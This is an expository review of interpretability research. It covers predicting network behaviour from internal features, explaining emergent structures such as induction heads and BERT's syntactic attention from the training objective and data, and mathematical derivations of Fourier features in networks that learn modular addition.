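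Ablating heads on familiar strings would not have revealed any of this. It lowered accuracy there by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24), partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly varied. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the lost heads on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If so, a head whose ablation has no effect on familiar inputs may still matter on unfamiliar ones.

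*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes between what researchers can read from such networks and what the networks use. Its findings were consistent across four harder versions of the task, each with new random starting weights.

### Networks that form questions

Li and colleagues repeated the forecast with 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in their seeds. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because they are the same word in all the training sentences.

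The rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

A model was predicted to move the main auxiliary if a head in its first three layers gave that auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that 45 of these 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary, compared with 8 of the other 20. The prediction was therefore right for 72% of the models, a small improvement on the 67% achieved by always guessing "main auxiliary".

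It is also unclear what these heads detect. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would also count as one of them. Ablating the heads changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models kept perfect accuracy on familiar ones, so the heads neither supported nor suppressed the behaviour. Li and colleagues accordingly present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general rule.

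### Forecasting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict which of its answers were correct. The five tasks were indirect object identification, checking whether a price lies between two limits, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and pretending not to know the Harry Potter books.

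The researchers changed each task in two ways that should not affect the answer, such as using a different currency symbol or adding typos. They chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy, so "unfamiliar" inputs here are unlike those used to find the mechanism, but may not differ from the model's training data.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research has found in the model. For indirect object identification, the algorithm works out whether the answer is the first or the second name and then outputs that name. The method has four steps:

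1. Use interchange interventions on familiar sentences that the model completes correctly to find the directions in its activations that hold the position, "first" or "second".
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar sentence and record its activity along these directions.
3. Copy this activity into runs on several familiar sentences.
4. Count how often the output changes as the algorithm requires.

Suppose the model answers an unfamiliar sentence with the first name. It completes the familiar sentence "Maria and Paul were working at the office, and Maria decided to give a pen to" with "Paul", the second name. If the activity copied from the unfamiliar sentence into the familiar one encodes "first", the output should change to "Maria". If 9 out of 10 familiar sentences give the required output, the score is 0.9, and the method predicts that the answer to the unfamiliar sentence is probably right,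 on the assumption that a model is more likely to be correct when it reaches its answer by the usual mechanism.

Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the model's answer or the unfamiliar sentence. If it comes from the sentence, the researcher already knows the right answer, so a good score on this task is less surprising.

Value probing takes less compute. After the same first step, the researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar inputs to distinguish the possible values, then applies it to the unfamiliar input. The researcher uses the probability of the most likely value to predict whether the network will answer correctly. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the method predicts a correct answer, but at 0.55 the value is unclear and an error is more likely. One weakness is that a clear but wrong value also gets a high probability.

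The table compares these methods with the model's confidence in its own output and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. It shows AUCs for one change to each task, using the best version of each method.

| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Last-token probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
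| Chinese names instead of American ones | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Example cities all from Suriname | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| A misleading extra option | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage grew with the size of the change. When the example cities came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. When they came from Suriname, the model was 72% accurate, and only simulation still scored as well as before.

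The 13.84% reflects both a new method and a new choice of features. Training the same kind of correctness probe on each set of features is a fairer comparison. Averaged over the ten changes, this probe scored 0.78 on causal features, 0.71 on the last token and 0.68 on background features, which are outside the known mechanism. In two of the tasks the causal features are at the last token, so the first two probes use nearly the same activations. On the other three tasks, the probe averaged 0.81 on causal features and 0.70 on the last token, which supports the claim that causal features transfer better.

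Causal features didn't always predict correctness better than background features. When Huang and colleagues rephrased the indirect-object sentences, the probe did better on background features (0.75) than on causal ones (0.67). Some features in early layers also had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. A causal role therefore makes a feature more likely to predict correctness well, but doesn't guarantee it.

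The method also requires researchers to know at least part of the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions on law or algebra, they know how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer. On familiar questions of this kind, counterfactual simulation did no better than the model's confidence.

### Does a predictive property have to be causal?

The two studies seem to conflict largely because they make different comparisons. Li and colleagues asked which of many networks follow a rule. A by-product of training can identify those networks if runs that learn the rule usually produce the by-product too. But its presence in a network doesn't vary from string to string, so it can't be used to predict which strings that network will misjudge.

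Huang and colleagues needed a signal that varies between inputs within a single network. An unfamiliar input can easily change a feature that the model doesn't use without changing the answer, and the feature then stops tracking whether the answer is correct. A feature that the model uses to produce its answer is less likely to change while the answer stays the same.

Li and colleagues defend the use of non-causal signs by appealing to instrumentalism, the view that a theory's job is to predict what we observe, rather than realism, which holds that the entities in a successful theory, such as quarks, really exist. For an instrumentalist, "this network represents nesting" is a good description if it predicts the network's outputs, even if no head carries out the rule. Li and colleagues note that geneticists also learn from correlations, such as the one between red hair and the response to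 painkillers, and that interventions can disturb unrelated processes. Their ablation results support them, because anyone relying on ablations on familiar strings would have dismissed heads that matter on other inputs.

One objection is that a correct forecast can be a coincidence. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes this point about models that do well on unfamiliar data. If training allows many solutions, a model may pass one unfamiliar test by accident and fail the next. Likewise, an internal sign that predicted behaviour on one set of unfamiliar strings may not do so on another. The link between heads and nesting also depends partly on the training settings, since the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 under new ones.

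Ablation removed the predictive attention pattern from the question-forming models without changing their behaviour, so the same forecasting rule would now classify all 59 as models that move the first auxiliary. Further training could have the same effect if it removed the pattern but kept the behaviour. A non-causal sign is also a poor guide to changing a network. For example, an engineer who removed sign-matching heads to suppress nesting would strengthen it instead.

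Despite these objections, an internal sign that doesn't cause the behaviour may still be useful for choosing among several retrained networks, provided someone has checked that it predicts the behaviour in similarly trained networks. An auditor with only one network can't establish such a correlation from that network alone, and so has more reason to ask for a causal mechanism.

A mechanism found on familiar inputs still needs testing on new ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a feature that controlled refusals in chat-formatted text but failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They want researchers to work out from familiar inputs alone, before a model's release, which other inputs will cause problems. That goal is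 harder than either forecasting study's, because Li and colleagues knew in advance which two rules their networks might follow, and Huang and colleagues selected changes that they had already seen lower the model's accuracy.

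## When is an explanation from the objective more than a plausible story?

New training runs and new inputs add cases to a sample, but we can't tell from the sample which differences between cases would matter. An explanation from the objective is meant to identify those differences.

### The parts of an explanation

The table sketches the parts of such an explanation for induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current token last time.

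| Part | Role in producing induction heads | What the explanation implies |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Training rewards correct predictions, including those inside repeated phrases | The heads shouldn't form if repeated phrases don't count towards the loss |
| Data | Text often repeats names and phrases | More repetition should make the heads form sooner |
| Architecture | A head can use the output of heads in earlier layers | A network with one layer of heads shouldn't form them in this way |
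| Optimiser | Gradient descent strengthens weights that already help a little | The heads should form late, or never, if half-formed ones don't help |
| Steps | Some heads pass on the previous token, and later heads come to use their output | Preventing the earlier heads should also prevent the later ones |

The optimiser is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether a property appears. For example, the outliers in the residual stream disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

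A description of a circuit doesn't explain why training produced it. Someone might show that an induction head in the second layer uses the output of a particular head in the first. That description would be just as accurate if an engineer had set the weights by hand, so it gives no reason to expect the same circuit in another training run.

### Useful properties, by-products and leftovers

Researchers who find an orderly structure in a network often assume that it is there because it helps. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised a similar assumption in evolutionary biology. They objected to colleagues who divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each. When a trait looked less than ideal, these colleagues blamed a trade-off with another adaptation, so even a poor design seemed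 to confirm their approach. Any dome supported by arches leaves roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. These spaces are a by-product of the structure, although the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that the spaces could seem to be the purpose of the design.

The machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra applies this criticism to neural networks in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*. She uses "creationism" to describe interpretability research that examines only the finished network and ignores how it developed. She later told Quanta Magazine (2025) that AI makes sense only in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, just as biology makes sense only in the light of evolution.

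A property can arise in three ways. It may be useful, meaning that training strengthens it because it lowers the loss. It may be a by-product of something useful, as some biologists think the human chin is. Or it may be a leftover that helped early in training but is no longer needed, like the human tailbone.

A property's origin affects how far we can rely on it. A useful property should last as long as the objective rewards it and training finds nothing better. A by-product may vanish when engineers change whatever it came with, even if the objective stays the same. A leftover may fade with longer training, or affect the output only on unfamiliar inputs.

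The 18 bracket networks that judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket probably did so because of a leftover that weight decay would have removed. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay, and none of the 60 one-layer networks trained with it behaved this way. The 18 networks can't have used this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts all the valid strings but also half of the invalid ones. That would give an accuracy of about 75%, and every network reached at least 99%.

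Many one-layer networks that came to count brackets also seemed to judge by the first symbol for a time during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the 18 networks learned this rule early and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. Weight decay would normally remove such a leftover rule, because it shrinks weights that no longer reduce the loss. The evidence comes from the networks' outputs, so the leftover circuit remains hypothetical.

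The presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads suppressed that rule. These heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that they are leftovers. The researchers suggest that the heads are by-products of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

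Ablating a finished network often can't show how a property arose. If other parts have adapted to a leftover from earlier in training, removing it can do damage even though the network could have managed without it. Ablation can also make a property look unimportant when the network needed it to reach its final solution but doesn't need it to use that solution. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra compares some such properties to webbing that lets an animal glide before its descendants develop wings.

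Saphra advises repeating any analysis on several checkpoints from the same run. She accepts that simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain kind of input, don't require this. Claims about causes require an intervention as well as checkpoints.

### Four ways to test an explanation

An explanation becomes more credible if researchers can do the following:

- derive the property mathematically in a case simple enough to solve;
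- predict its form before looking for it;
- change the objective or the data and find that the property changes as the explanation implies;
- rule out other explanations of the same observations.

A derivation shows that the property follows from stated assumptions, but real networks may not meet them. For example, Shi and colleagues' theory of linear autoencoders correctly implied that image classifiers trained with weight decay would agree across seeds, but it didn't explain the agreement they also found without weight decay.

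Predictions are rarer than they seem. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most studies of early signs of a new ability start from the finished mechanism. Researchers use the mechanism to decide what to measure, then use saved checkpoints to show that the measure rose before the ability appeared. Because they chose the measure knowing the outcome, this is weak evidence that it would have predicted the ability in advance.

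Saphra's essay in The Gradient gives an example of rival explanations. Suppose a language model gives grammatically linked words similar vectors. It may have learned grammar, or only which words tend to occur together. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" are linked grammatically but are also a common pair, so the similarity of their vectors fits both explanations equally well.

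Saphra, Juneja and their colleagues found clusters of fine-tuned models, and slower training may explain part of the difference between the better cluster and the worse one. Some models in the worse cluster moved to the better one as training continued. Models near the centre of the worse cluster stayed there, which doesn't fit the idea that they were only slower to reach the better one.

### Training BERT without syntactic attention

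BERT is a masked language model, which learns by predicting words hidden from a text. Some of its attention heads are known to specialise, each in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure, and in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* they changed the training objective to test whether it is useful.

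Earlier researchers had observed these heads in finished models and found that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. But in 25 copies of BERT trained from different seeds, the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate significantly with prediction error or grammatical ability. Saphra, who took part in the study, thinks the natural differences between the copies may have been too small to affect behaviour. If so, training more copies from different seeds would not have settled the question.

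The team measured syntactic attention by using the attention heads to predict which word each word depends on. The attachment score is the share of correct predictions. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test made of pairs of similar sentences, with one acceptable sentence in each pair. The model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 0.5.

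In ordinary training with three seeds, the attachment score rose abruptly after about 20,000 steps, together with a steep fall in the loss. Grammatical ability improved sharply just afterwards. This order suggests that the model needs syntactic attention to learn grammar, but two skills can also appear one after the other without any connection. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

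loss = prediction error + λ Σ γ(i, j).

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. If a sentence has three linked pairs with largest weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 1.9. With λ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.0019, which the network can reduce by attending to other words instead.

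The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

| Syntactic attention during training | Prediction error | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

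Rewarding syntactic attention made both the attachment score and grammatical ability rise earlier. Penalising it throughout training prevented the jump in the attachment score and left the models worse at grammar. This is strong evidence against coincidence, because intervening on syntactic attention also changed grammatical ability. The experiment also avoids the main weakness of ablation. A network that never developed syntactic attention can't have built other parts around it, so its poor results don't come from a sudden loss.

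Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical ability. With a BLiMP score of 0.67, the penalised model keeps about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, and they note that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty may also have hurt the model by making useful information harder to read, since grammatically linked words are often the most informative ones for filling a gap. Penalising attention to equally informative words that have no grammatical link would help to separate this effect from the effect of losing syntactic attention.

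Syntactic attention also has a drawback. When Chen and colleagues penalised it, the loss began to fall sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, so the models had found a competing strategy. The researchers think this strategy depends less on which words are close to the gap. Models penalised for only the first 3,000 steps later developed syntactic attention and had a slightly lower prediction error than ordinary ones. However, the researchers had chosen 3,000 from several options because it gave the lowest error, and the advantage faded with longer training. When they kept the penalty for much longer, the attachment score never jumped, even after they removed the penalty.

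The objective therefore rewards syntactic attention without guaranteeing it. The experiment is evidence that this property is useful, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training reaches it before the competing strategy.

### Changing the training data

Two studies from 2026 tested the explanation of induction heads sketched above. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained language models with two layers and 3 million parameters. They estimated how much each token in the training text affected each attention head, and used these estimates to select tokens, most of which continued a phrase repeated from earlier in the text. They then multiplied these tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting.

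With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Ordinary models usually had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The failure at 0 is evidence that induction heads are not a by-product of some other skill. If they were, they should have formed even though the models gained nothing from predicting the selected tokens.

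*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to the heads while the heads were forming, in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, such as XML code or meaningless strings. Ignoring at most 10% of the examples, chosen by this estimate, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random examples had almost no effect.

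The heads eventually reached similar strength in all these models. They continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples in the period. Repetition is so common in text that removing some of it only slows their development, whereas Wang and Murfet removed the reward for it throughout training. The results suggest that induction heads depend on repetition in general rather than on particular examples, so they are likely to form again when the training text changes, unless the new text contains very little repetition.

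Wang and Murfet also tried to control which rule the bracket networks learn. They started from a theory about an idealised learner choosing between two solutions, A and B, that fit the data equally well. Each solution has a learning coefficient, c, which is low if many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Leaving out smaller terms, the odds of A against B after n examples are

n^(c_B − c_A).

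If A's coefficient is lower by 0.5 and there are 10,000 examples, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of A. Wang and Murfet assume that ordinary training favours A in a similar way. This hypothesis has some support.

To raise the coefficient of one rule at a time, they added strings that both rules reject. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and their running bracket count is below zero more often than above it, as in "))(())". They trained 100 networks on each version of the data and measured their nesting scores, which are higher the more closely a network follows the nesting rule.

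| Added strings | Intended change | Measured change | Mean nesting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Raise the coefficient for nesting | As intended | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Raise the coefficient for counting | Both coefficients fell, nesting's by more | 0.497 |

Both additions changed the networks' behaviour in the predicted direction, but the almost-equal strings did so through unexpected intermediate steps. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method failed here because it relies on an approximation for very small changes to the data, and the actual changes were larger. If they had measured only the nesting scores, both results would have seemed to fully confirm the explanation. Researchers who test an explanation should therefore check the intermediate steps as well as the outcome.

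### Objections

The objective alone doesn't determine the solution. Bracket networks that differed only in their seeds could learn different rules, and BERT could settle on another strategy if syntactic attention came too late. An explanation that mentions only the objective therefore fails. One that includes the other parts may still give only the probability of a solution, but researchers can test that probability by training enough networks. The fall in the mean nesting score from 0.310 to 0.004 is a clear result even though nobody could have predicted which rule a particular seed would produce.

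Researchers can also easily invent an explanation after seeing the result. Li and colleagues found that weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but made the nesting rule more common in networks with two. Someone could explain either result by saying that weight decay favours the simpler rule, then calling whichever rule became more common "simpler". To avoid this, researchers need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the outcome. The learning coefficient is one candidate, because Wang and Murfet could measure it on existing networks before they trained new ones.

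The most practical objection is that retraining the largest models repeatedly to test an explanation is too expensive. Chen, Luo and Pan retrained models of up to 160 million parameters. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, they identified influential examples but didn't test them by retraining.

Larger experiments are possible when the question justifies the expense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes Deep Ignorance, a project in which researchers filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge. This shows that interventions on data can work at that size, although the project tested the models' knowledge, not how they represented it.

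If a developer has saved checkpoints, researchers can test some explanations without retraining. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigates a stage of training when a language model does worse than chance at completing sentences such as the one about Anna and Tom. The model tends to repeat "Tom", the name that occurs twice. When performance was worst, the heads that promote the repeated name were already reducing accuracy, while the computation that later suppresses that name was still weak. The study tested this account by replacing the output of selected heads and by transplanting weights from later checkpoints into earlier ones. Such experiments can explain the order of events in one run, but they can't show what different data would have produced.

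Small models can provide evidence about larger ones if the explanation depends on conditions that both meet. Chen, Luo and Pan generated artificial text from patterns that had influenced the 14-million-parameter model. Adding this text to the training data raised induction scores by 10 to 16% at all four model sizes they tested. For a much larger model, researchers could at least easily check that the training data contain repetition and the architecture has several attention layers. These checks couldn't rule out that the larger model finds a better strategy that makes induction heads unnecessary.

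### Which properties are likely to have an explanation?

Trott proposes looking first at functions that are close to the prediction task. Induction heads work directly on sequences of tokens, which are what the model has to predict, and researchers didn't define them from an abstract human concept. Copying the token that came next last time is an obvious way to predict a repeated phrase. The same operation may extend from exact repetitions to looser ones, so it could help explain more complex behaviour. By this standard, a head that tracks the previous token is a better candidate than a direction for honesty, because representing honesty is more steps removed from predicting text.

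This is a sensible way to choose what to study, but it can't replace a test. Although syntax is a linguist's concept, training BERT without syntactic attention made its predictions worse. Even when a function is close to the task, the obvious explanation may be incomplete. For example, the last word helps to predict the next, which seems enough to explain why some heads track the previous token. But in Wang and Murfet's small models, these heads also became weaker when repeated phrases didn't count towards the loss, so at least part of their value came from supplying information to induction heads.

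## Where has a property been derived from the objective?

For a few emergent properties, researchers have gone beyond experiments and worked out mathematically why training should produce them.

### Gradients that trace the object

Srinivas and colleagues use the data manifold to explain why the input gradients of robust image classifiers tend to trace the object. The data manifold is the thin, curved surface that real photographs occupy in the space of all possible pixel combinations. A picture of a bird moves along this surface if the bird turns its head slightly, but leaves it if random speckle is added.

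They measure how much of a model's sensitivity to noise comes from noise that leaves the manifold:

ρ = average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² / average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]².

Here f is the model's output for one class, x is a picture, u is random noise, and u_off is the part of the noise that points off the manifold. For very small noise, the output changes by the gradient times the noise, so ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If off-manifold noise doesn't change the model's output, the gradient can only point in directions that real pictures vary in.

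Suppose each picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in every real picture. A model that computes 3x₁ + x₂ has the gradient (3, 1). This is the sum of (2, 2), which points along the manifold, and (1, −1), which points off it. Their squared lengths are 8 and 2, so ρ is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2. A model that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ gives the same output on every real picture, but its ρ is 0 and its heatmap marks both pixels equally.

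Ordinary training scores these two models the same. One form of robust training favors the second because it adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which is 10 for the first model and 8 for the second. The penalty applies equally in all directions, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity off the manifold doesn't help it classify real pictures, so the penalty should reduce that sensitivity first.

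Srinivas and colleagues also consider the best possible classifier, which knows exactly how likely each picture is under each class. Its gradient for class i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j).

They assume that every gradient on the right-hand side lies along the data manifold. If the background is unrelated to the class, it contributes equally to each gradient. Because the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, the background's contributions cancel, leaving only the object's.

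To test the theory, the researchers trained classifiers on small photographs from ten classes, using several robust training methods at many strengths. Each photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and a separate network estimated 128 directions in which real pictures vary around it. Nobody knows the gradients of the best classifier, so they compared the models' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned which changes make a picture more probable.

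| Robust training | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | Higher than along it | Normal | High | Low |
| Moderate | Falls | Roughly unchanged | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Falls | Drops steeply | Falls |

The theory predicts this order, including the loss of accuracy once sensitivity along the manifold falls. In another test, the researchers placed a letter "A" above or below a handwritten digit. Noise on the letter affected an ordinary classifier less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger for a robust classifier.

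Only part of this explanation has been proved. The link between ρ and the gradient is exact for very small noise, but Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training lowers ρ in deep networks. Their argument about the best classifier also concerns probabilities, but they measured gradients before the softmax. The classification loss alone doesn't fully determine those gradients. If the whole image carries information about the class, even the best classifier's gradient won't single out the object.

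### Addition as rotation

A more complete derivation exists for small networks that learn modular addition. These networks add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by p, as 10 + 3 gives 1 on a clock.

For p = 5, we can place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72° apart. Adding 3 and 4 then means rotating by 216° and then by 288°. The total is 504°, or one full turn plus 144°, so the answer is 2. We could also place the numbers 144° apart, so that counting from 0 to 4 and back to 0 takes two turns around the circle. The number of turns, k, is called the frequency.

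A network can score each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest for the correct answer. For 3 + 4, the scores are:

| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If we plot the weights of a neuron in a trained network against the numbers 0 to p − 1, they follow a cosine curve with a single frequency. Researchers call these patterns Fourier features. The task doesn't require them, since weights without this structure can also give every correct answer.

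### Why waves give the largest margin

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin to explain the waves. For one pair of numbers, the margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of a wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest of these gaps over all pairs. In the table, the gap is 2.5 when both frequencies contribute and 0.69 when only one does.

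Training lowers the loss by widening the gaps, while a penalty keeps the weights small. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty approaches zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest margin possible for a given size of weights. Morwani and colleagues work out what a network with the largest margin looks like.

Their network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input. For the numbers a and b, a neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² w to the logits, where u and v are its input weights, one for each number, and w is its output weights. The proof has four main steps:

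1. Treat all pairs as equally hard, as the symmetry of the task suggests, and compare the correct answer with the average wrong one. The margin is then a sum of separate contributions from the neurons.
2. Rewrite each neuron's weights as sums of waves. Its contribution is proportional to Σ û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k), where û(k) is the strength of frequency k in u. A frequency therefore helps only if it is present in u, v and w.
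3. Find the best neuron. Its contribution multiplies three strengths, but the limit on its weights applies to the sum of their squares, so it does best with a single frequency. If all three strengths are 1, the squares add up to 3 and the product is 1. Spreading the same total over two frequencies reduces each strength to 0.71, and the two products add up to only 0.71.
4. Combine neurons of every frequency so that all wrong answers get the same low logit, as in the last column of the table. The average wrong answer is then also the highest one, so the simplification in step 1 makes no difference.

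The resulting theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In any such network with the largest margin, each active neuron has a single frequency and all (p − 1)/2 frequencies appear. The theorem also gives the largest margin, √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

When Morwani and colleagues trained a network that met these conditions, its margin approached the predicted value and its neurons had almost exactly one frequency each. The conditions are unusual because the network is trained on every pair of numbers and the penalty sums the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay sums the squares. But the property also held approximately outside the theorem's assumptions. In a more typical ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the main frequency accounted for about 90% of the squared strength of a neuron's wave.

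### Does gradient descent find this solution?

A theorem about the best solution doesn't show that training will reach it, so He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse the training process itself in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They find that frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves are best aligned wins, because it grows exponentially faster than the others.

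The main experiments used ReLU networks with 512 neurons, the AdamW optimiser and p = 23. Each neuron had one frequency, and all 11 appeared across the network. The starting weights determine which frequency each neuron gets, so another seed should produce the same kinds of neurons in different places. However, the proof relies mainly on neurons that square their input and on very small starting weights.

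For a similar network, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that Fourier features appear one after another during training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier theory assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights. The paper instead works out which statistics of the training data enter the largest terms of the gradient, and derives the waves from those terms. The same approach can predict what structure might form in networks that learn XOR.

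Other predictions depend more on the architecture. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with several hidden layers, or with trainable vectors for the numbers, use far fewer frequencies, and that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They prove that this many randomly chosen frequencies can separate the correct answer from the wrong ones reasonably well, although the largest margin still requires all the frequencies.

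A derivation can also fail by leaving out the structure of the data. Neural collapse is a general theory of how trained classifiers arrange their classes. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that this theory predicts p − 1 dimensions for addition modulo p, or 58 when p = 59, whereas trained networks typically place the numbers on a two-dimensional circle.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also combine the same waves in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that both start by placing the numbers on a circle.

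The clock algorithm adds the angles. This requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

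This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 12 and 6 also add up to 6, but their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The pizza algorithm's formula for the logits multiplies the clock's cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is close to 0 for nearly opposite numbers. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

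Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the logits of a network with fixed, uniform attention, compared with 75% for the clock formula. As they allowed networks to use more attention, the networks switched from the pizza formula to the clock formula. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched.

Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers met a strict criterion for placing the numbers on circles. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

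Two later studies argue that these networks have more in common than they appear to. McCracken and colleagues describe a more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5 is 11. Similarly, the neurons of one frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate. This description covers clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention.

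Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency formed the flat disc expected of a pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

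Their mathematical argument assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of one wave for a and one for b. It also concerns the input to the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues had found differences in the output. The logit of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in their pizza network but much less in their clock network. Whether the two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on whether we compare their first-layer inputs or their outputs.

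| Claim | How well the derivation supports it |
|---|---|
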